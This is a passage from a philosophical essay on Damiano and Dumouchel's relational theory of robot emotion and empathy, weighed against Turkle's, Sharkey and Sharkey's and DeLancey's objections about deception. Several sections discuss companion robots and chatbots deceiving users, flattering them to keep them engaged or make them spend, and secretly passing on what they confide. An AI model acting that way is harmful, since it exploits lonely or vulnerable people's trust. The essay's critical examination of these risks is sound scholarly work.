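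Pang and colleagues measured how the robot's tone followed the person's and how the person's tone changed in response. They compared their full system with one in which the language model received only the person's words, without the emotional scores. The robot's tone moved in the same direction as the person's, positive or negative, in 60% of turns with the full system and 46% with the simpler one. After a negative turn, the person's next turn was less negative 100% of the time with the full system and 72% of the time with the simpler one.

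This is the right sort of experiment, but only five people took part, for five minutes with each system, and Pang and colleagues report no significance tests. The rise from 46% to 60% is partly a result of the design, because they gave the language model the person's scores and told it to take them into account. People are also likely to follow a very negative remark with a milder one, whatever the robot does. Across all turns, people's words on average became slightly less pleasant from one turn to the next with the full system and slightly more pleasant with the simpler one.

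The sensing step can also fail. In *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It*, Argasiński (2026) put 20 people through a virtual-reality bus crash with six scripted events, including an explosion and a miscarriage. Every event made them feel much worse, but they did not report feeling more aroused, and their skin and heart signals changed only for the most startling events. A machine that relied on those signals would have failed to detect most of the emotional effects.

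Argasiński did not test robots or the reading of faces and voices, so the result does not apply directly to Misty or NAO. Damiano and Dumouchel might also reply that a partner in coordination only has to respond to expressions, not detect hidden feelings. That would be enough for small talk, but a robot meant to calm a frightened patient has to find out whether the patient is calm.

### Puppets and stuffed toys

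Damiano and Dumouchel argue that robots, as "sophisticated dolls," can reproduce part of affective coordination together with a person, while agreeing that robots are objects and that designers borrow from puppetry to make users suspend their disbelief. Critics object that a robot is just a more advanced puppet. They say that it can't return anyone's affection because it has no emotional states, and that a person may become attached to it only as a child becomes attached to a doll.

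DeLancey tries to show that this leads to an absurd conclusion, using a sentence from *Living with Robots* that compares life with emotional robots to the relationships we have with pets "or that a child has with a stuffed toy animal". He argues that a dog's capacity for emotion is enough for us to owe it some moral respect. If emotion is a relation between partners, a dog's capacity for emotion is its capacity to be a partner in such a relation. The book's comparison implies that a stuffed toy can be a partner too, so we would also owe the toy some respect.

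Damiano and Dumouchel can avoid this by denying that partnership earns moral respect. They could say that we owe the dog respect because it can suffer, whatever its place in an exchange. This seems to be the right answer, but they would then have to recognise that something happens inside the dog, and not inside the toy, that matters a great deal morally. Most people would call that feeling. They could keep their definition of emotion only by leaving out the part of the dog's life that DeLancey cares about.

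In 2020 they addressed the problem differently, by denying that the toy is a partner. They wrote that social robots can be affective agents rather than just "emotional regulators", their term for things like stuffed toys and comfort food that people use to manage their moods. The difference is presumably that a robot's expression responds to the person's, while a teddy bear's never changes. This is a clear improvement on the sentence from the book, and researchers could test it. They could record Paro's movements during one visit and replay them during another, so that the seal no longer responded to anything the person did. If the person behaved no differently, Paro would have been working as a regulator in both visits.

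### Can people empathise with a robot?

Malinowska (2021), in *Can I Feel Your Pain?*, argues that what people feel for robots is empathy in the proper sense. She had defended Damiano and Dumouchel's relational view in an earlier article, but here she works with a more conventional definition, which has five conditions. One person empathises with another when:

1. the first is in some emotional, bodily and cognitive state;
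2. the emotional or bodily part of that state is similar in type to the other's;
3. observing, imagining or inferring the other's state set it off;
4. the first is trying to understand the other's state; and
5. the first knows that the other is the source of it.

Since a robot has no emotional state to resemble, Malinowska revises the second condition to refer to the state that the robot communicates through speech, face and movement. She cites brain-imaging studies in which people who watched a robot being kicked reacted much as they did to a person being hurt. She adds that people do not respond this way to every object. In other experiments, they showed mirror responses when they saw a needle go into a person but not when they saw one go into a tomato. She also points out that psychologists often study empathy with photographs of actors, and would have to discard many of their findings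 if a feigned expression ruled out empathy.

The argument from actors shows that the observer's response is real, which an internalist never doubted. Someone who weeps for an actor and then learns that he was only acting was still wrong about him. Malinowska's conditions also concern only the human, and a film of a robot could meet them just as well as a robot in the room could.

In a footnote, she says that the five conditions can be reconciled with the relational view. This seems to overstate their compatibility, because conditions 2 and 4 describe a person who matches and tries to understand someone else's state, and Damiano and Dumouchel reject this picture of empathy.

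### Does the account cover chatbots?

According to DeLancey's review, *Living with Robots* requires a social robot to be "present", meaning that people are supposed to notice it and deal with it, whereas a toaster fades into the background. Dumouchel gave Huby and Ervas a stricter definition of robots as three-dimensional objects that move in physical space and can change it, and he called them entirely different from a phone app. He also had a political reason for the distinction, which was that ChatGPT answers millions of people and so concentrates power in the company that owns it, while Paro or KASPAR deals with a few people in one place.

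Damiano has not extended the account to chatbots either. In *Epistemologia dell'empatia artificiale* (2024), Damiano wrote only of "robotic agents". Damiano's entry "Artificial empathy", forthcoming in *The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Theoretical and Philosophical Psychology*, ascribes the capacity to "artificial agents—particularly social robots", which could include chatbots but does not name them. The entry also defines artificial empathy by interactions that users interpret as empathic. This puts artificial empathy back in the user's perception, though Damiano and Dumouchel had said that a robot's social character does not belong there. However, the entry goes on to describe newer approaches that treat empathy as relational, embodied and distributed.

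The definition of affective coordination doesn't obviously require a body that moves around. Tone of voice counts as affective expression, and a voice assistant has one. Two friends can quarrel and make up by text message, so the lack of a voice and posture may not rule out a text chatbot. Misty's replies come from the same kind of language model that runs chatbots, so parts of that robot fall on both sides of Dumouchel's distinction.

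*Emotional coregulation in close relationships with AI agents* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that bodies matter so much. Conversations with either of two AI agents improved people's moods, and how human the agent seemed did not predict the improvement. The contribution of a virtual body remained unclear. Facchin and Zanotti, in *Affective artificial agents as sui generis affective artifacts*, treat both software and robots as a special kind of affective artifact, a term philosophers use for objects that shape people's emotional lives. This places a chatbot and Paro closer to what Damiano and Dumouchel call emotional regulators than to partners.

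The preprint *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* is nearer to Damiano and Dumouchel's position. People often feel cared for by AI, but standard models of empathy centre on the empathiser's own embodied emotion, which AI lacks, so the preprint proposes a different definition. Damiano and Dumouchel don't require inner emotion in the empathiser either, whether human or machine. But they require more than a user who feels cared for, because each side must also affect what the other does next. A chatbot meets this requirement more clearly than Paro does, since each of its replies depends on what the user has just written.

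## Is a robot that shows emotion deceiving people?

The most common ethical objection to social robots is that they deceive the people who use them. The psychologist Sherry Turkle bases her version on years of fieldwork with children and old people. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) argues that a machine that makes eye contact or follows someone around a room presses our "Darwinian buttons". In her account, people respond as they would to a creature that cares about them, first wanting to look after it and then imagining that it cares for them in return.

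One of Turkle's cases is Ruth, a 72-year-old nursing-home resident whose son had broken off contact with her. Ruth decided that Paro, the robot seal, was as depressed as she was. She comforted herself by stroking it and telling it that life was hard. Turkle doesn't deny that this felt good, but she asks whether an attachment based on a fiction might still be bad for us as moral beings.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception needs no intention. They are replying to defenders of Paro, who point out that its makers never meant anyone to think it was alive. The viceroy butterfly deceives birds because it looks like the inedible monarch, and nobody planned the resemblance. Some people with dementia take toy dolls for real babies, though the manufacturers made the dolls for children. In the same way, a robot deceives anyone who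 believes that it cares about them, whatever its designers intended.

Sharkey and Sharkey think such deception is wrong when it does harm. Children might come to prefer a companion that always agrees with them, and so not learn the give and take of friendship. Relatives might visit an old person less because they think the robot is company enough. Users might confide in a robot that passes their secrets to a company or uses their affection to sell them things. But Sharkey and Sharkey accept robots that entertain and acknowledge that Paro can relieve distress.

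Sharkey and Sharkey show that a critic can call an illusion deceptive and still ask, robot by robot, whether it hurts anyone. This weakens part of Damiano and Dumouchel's reply, in which they maintain that anyone who starts from the premise that social robots deceive people can coherently only condemn them all. Turkle does come close to condemning them all. She wrote in 2010 that such technologies "should not be allowed into the realm of human relationships".

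### The temperamental jigsaw

In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Sharkey and Sharkey worried about robots that exploit children's natural anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat nonhuman things as if they were human. Damiano and Dumouchel answer that adults share this tendency and that it is not a mistake.

Damiano and Dumouchel give the example of a friend who lends you his jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental". He is telling you to take care, hinting that he worries more about your work than his machine, and trusting you to find out how to handle it. You would misunderstand him if you thought he believed the saw has moods. They argue that a full list of the saw's faults could not replace the warning, because a list gives instructions, whereas by warning you he treats you as someone who can judge.

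They say much the same about a driver who complains that her car breaks down on purpose. She has no theory about the car's mind. She could once explain the car by what she used it for, but now she has to explain its behaviour by reference to the car itself. People are the most familiar things she explains this way, so she talks about the car as if it were a person. On this view, anthropomorphism is mainly a tool for interacting, and it draws on an ability to coordinate with others that very young infants already have.

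Some of Turkle's own research supports this. In 2001, she and her colleagues introduced 30 children aged 5 to 13 to Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Cog's main developer then spent half an hour showing each child how it tracked eyes and copied movements, reducing the robot to a long list of instructions on a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. If they had treated Cog as a playmate only because they misunderstood the machinery, the lesson should have made more difference. But they also hoped for Cog's affection, and they still hoped for it after the lesson.

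The jigsaw differs from a robot that shows emotion because nobody designed the saw to invite the friend's word, "temperamental". Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, reports that Turkle makes this distinction in her new book of the same name. For Turkle, naming a car is "a projection of personhood onto the inanimate", but a program that says "I" is a deception.

Damiano and Dumouchel show that people can treat a thing as an agent without believing anything false about it. They also concede that doing so often leads to beliefs about the thing's mental states, some of them false. The example of the jigsaw owner does not cover Ruth, because she apparently had such a belief and the owner does not.

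### What could the robot be faking?

Damiano and Dumouchel also argue from their theory of emotion that a robot's sad face does not report anything, so it cannot falsely report a sadness that the robot lacks. They add that the robot is taking part in a shared process, which they contrast with manipulating an individual's emotions.

Even if Damiano's account of emotion is right, Ruth may still believe that Paro minds what happens to her, and a new definition of "emotion" doesn't change that belief. If jewellers agreed to call brass a kind of gold, a customer who thought she was buying the old kind would still have a complaint. Taking part in an exchange doesn't rule out manipulation either, since con artists also take part and are usually very responsive.

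Damiano and Dumouchel could give a better answer using their own idea that sincerity is consistency. If Ruth thinks that Paro cares about her, she will expect it to notice when she falls ill and to try to get help. Paro will do neither, so her belief is a bad guide to what it will do next, and they could say that she is mistaken without mentioning inner states. The drawback is that a robot that reliably noticed her illness, called a nurse and asked after her the next day would count as sincere, even if it felt nothing. Ruth might disagree if she had thought that somebody was worried about her.

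Damiano and Dumouchel argue that relations with robots are of a new kind, limited but genuine. They deny that affective coordination with a robot is an inferior copy of the human kind, or "less of the same", and compare this to the mistake of seeing artificial intelligence as a superior version of human intelligence. Many users may already see their relations with robots as a new kind, since studies that Damiano and Dumouchel cite found that people place social robots somewhere between alive and not alive.

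This is good advice for users who know what they are dealing with, but a new kind of relation can still replace an old one. Jonathan, a 74-year-old in Turkle's nursing-home research, wished his robot doll were smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person who might criticise him. Richard, a former colleague of Turkle's, had been severely disabled in an accident, and some of the staff at his rehabilitation centre had hurt him on purpose. He said a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the sadist, who "had a story" that he could find out about. Both men know that robots are not people, but they disagree about how much the difference matters. We cannot use Damiano and Dumouchel's distinction to decide who is right.

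### A therapy robot and a sex robot

Damiano and Dumouchel apply the deception charge to two projects: robots that help autistic children develop social skills, and sex robots with a built-in "rape option". Damiano and Dumouchel argue that objecting to simulation misses the main ethical difference between the projects, since both involve it. The therapy robot is meant to strengthen vulnerable people, while the sex robot encourages rape and makes it banal.

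Damiano and Dumouchel think the charge of deception may even help the sex robot's defenders. If the robot's suffering is only simulated, so is the violence, and the user can say it hurts nobody. They conclude that the critics give violent entertainment robots an "implicit legitimization". In their own view, the user commits rape rather than simulating it, because he violates an agent in a social setting, even if that agent cannot react as a human being would.

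Damiano and Dumouchel are right that deception is not what is wrong with the sex robot, since its buyer presumably knows that it is a machine. But a principle against deception does not permit every act it fails to prohibit, just as laws against false advertising do not permit assault. Turkle could condemn the robot because it teaches its users to enjoy violating someone, which is nearly the reason Damiano and Dumouchel give. That reason requires evidence about what users go on to do, but no particular theory of emotion. Damiano and Dumouchel also claim that talk of simulation leads users to think their violence has no consequences, but they offer no evidence for this.

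The claim that the act is rape in the full sense is harder to defend. Rape wrongs a person who does not consent, and this robot has no feelings and no will to override. Calling it an agent because it coordinates with people does not make it a victim. Dumouchel told Huby and Ervas that he finds debates about whether robots should have rights meaningless, a view that is hard to reconcile with the idea that a user can violate a robot.

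The charge of deception also applies, in part, to the therapy robot. Damiano and Dumouchel accept that somebody needs to ask about the illusion of mutual care. They interpret the therapy as using a child's readiness to anthropomorphise, which is one part of the child's capacity for coordination, to help other parts that work less well. This may explain how the therapy works, but a child could improve socially and still wrongly believe that the robot loves him.

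### Synthetic ethics

Damiano and Dumouchel propose synthetic ethics, which applies the synthetic method to moral questions. They want researchers to put people and robots together in experiments, examine the resulting behaviour from an ethical point of view, and use what they learn to improve the robots. Ethicists would join a project when engineers first conceive it, instead of giving engineers a list of rules afterwards. People might also learn about themselves, such as how their values change when they deal with machines.

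Damiano and Dumouchel take part of the idea from Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which they describe as openness to the unexpected and careful attention to what is new. They expect to discover rules as new cases require them. They ask how designers can make robots work as "social connectors" that strengthen ties between people, and how robots can support relationships with people who have special needs and stimulate a child's development without damaging it.

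Sharkey and Sharkey's position is closer to Damiano and Dumouchel's than it appears from the argument over deception. For example, Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that it would help to make every robot keep reminding its user that it is a machine. The reminders might not prevent attachment, and they could spoil the comfort that some patients get from a robot pet. They and Damiano and Dumouchel disagree mainly about what should happen before the evidence is available. Sharkey and Sharkey would make manufacturers prove that a robot is safe, as drug companies must, and would ban sensitive uses with babies, young children and vulnerable old people until they had done so. Damiano and Dumouchel do not propose either rule.

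Sharkey and Sharkey cite a 2013 randomised controlled trial to support the view that robot pets such as Paro can improve vulnerable people's health and well-being. The better moods in the 2026 study of emotional coregulation are also encouraging, but they don't show whether someone is seeing less of their friends.

Turkle reports that nursing-home staff liked Paro because it gave residents something to talk about, and that many families found it easier to leave a parent with the robot than in front of a television. The parents may have been happier with the robot, or the families may have made shorter visits. To find out, researchers would have to count visits over several months and ask residents whether they feel lonely.

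Evidence about young children will be harder to get. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that nobody could ethically leave babies with robots to see what happens. They rely instead on evidence from neglected children in Romanian orphanages and from Harry Harlow's experiments, in which he left infant monkeys with artificial mothers made of wire or cloth. Both situations are much more extreme than a childhood with two parents and a robot. So an experimental ethics may have the least evidence about some of the users at greatest risk.

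Good results would not settle every ethical question either. Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, an article that Damiano edited and Dumouchel reviewed, compares simulated empathy with lying, which would not be ethically good even if studies showed that it had benefits. Aristotle's practically wise person could judge such cases by drawing on an account of the good life. Damiano and Dumouchel refer to flourishing and moral growth, but they do not say how to weigh a resident's calmer afternoons against fewer visits from her daughter.

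### Robots that flatter for money

DeLancey begins his review of *Living with Robots* with "Stacey", an automated caller that rings him every day. A woman's voice apologises for dropping the phone, laughs nervously and tries to sell him a holiday. DeLancey expects robots to imitate emotion much more convincingly. He predicts that they will smile at their owners and praise them constantly while feeling nothing, and will convince some people to neglect other people and spend money on the robots' upkeep. He thinks these machines fake their emotions, and that only living or sentient beings deserve moral respect and a share of our resources. He complains that Damiano and Dumouchel have ruled this answer out.

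They have given up the simplest objection to such a machine, but they have others. A robot that draws its owner away from her friends fails as a social connector. One that turns cold when she stops paying is insincere by the test of consistency. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of a toy robot, Cozmo, that was described as having "real emotions". Dumouchel can call this false advertising, since he says that robots do not have emotions.

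DeLancey's answer may also achieve less than he hopes, because the children who admired Cog had just seen how it worked and still kept trying to win its affection. Fake emotion is also only part of the problem, since a salesman who is truly fond of his elderly customers can still take their savings. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher separates deception about a robot's superficial states from deception about its hidden ones. A robot that seems fond of its owner raises the question of the first kind, while one that secretly passes on what she confides is an example of the second. Damiano and Dumouchel can condemn the secret sharing without first deciding what an emotion is.

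Synthetic ethics offers designers advice but cannot stop a company from selling a profitable robot, and some companies will have good commercial reasons to ignore the advice. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), Turkle thinks chatbots simulate empathy to keep users engaged. For a company that makes its money that way, a robot that sends its owner back to her friends is a worse product. Sharkey and Sharkey suggest laws to stop robot companions from using people's data to manipulate them, which would restrain companies more than advice would.

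Alfieri and Larghi (2025), in *Perspectives in Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Cognition*, report that Damiano's group at IULM collaborates with two robot manufacturers, PAL Robotics and Oversonic Robotics. Such collaboration can give philosophers an influence on design that outside critics rarely have, but it also makes independent testing more important. Damiano seeks an ethical approach that can make the spread of these robots socially sustainable. The subtitle of her 2024 essay on artificial empathy describes this as a transition from "an ethics of limits to an ethics of possibilities", though DeLancey's flatterers are a reason to keep some of the limits.

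Dumouchel raised a different worry about ethics when he told Huby and Ervas that people often frame a problem as ethical to avoid its political side, and that ethical discussions can exclude some voices from a decision. He also said that technology now tends to take power away from its users, and called this a political and economic choice. His point also applies to synthetic ethics. Turkle recounts that the Japanese government, expecting too few young people to look after the old, decided to build robots instead of bringing in foreign carers. Researchers could test whether nursing home residents like their robot, but the experiment would not settle whether Japan should have admitted the carers.
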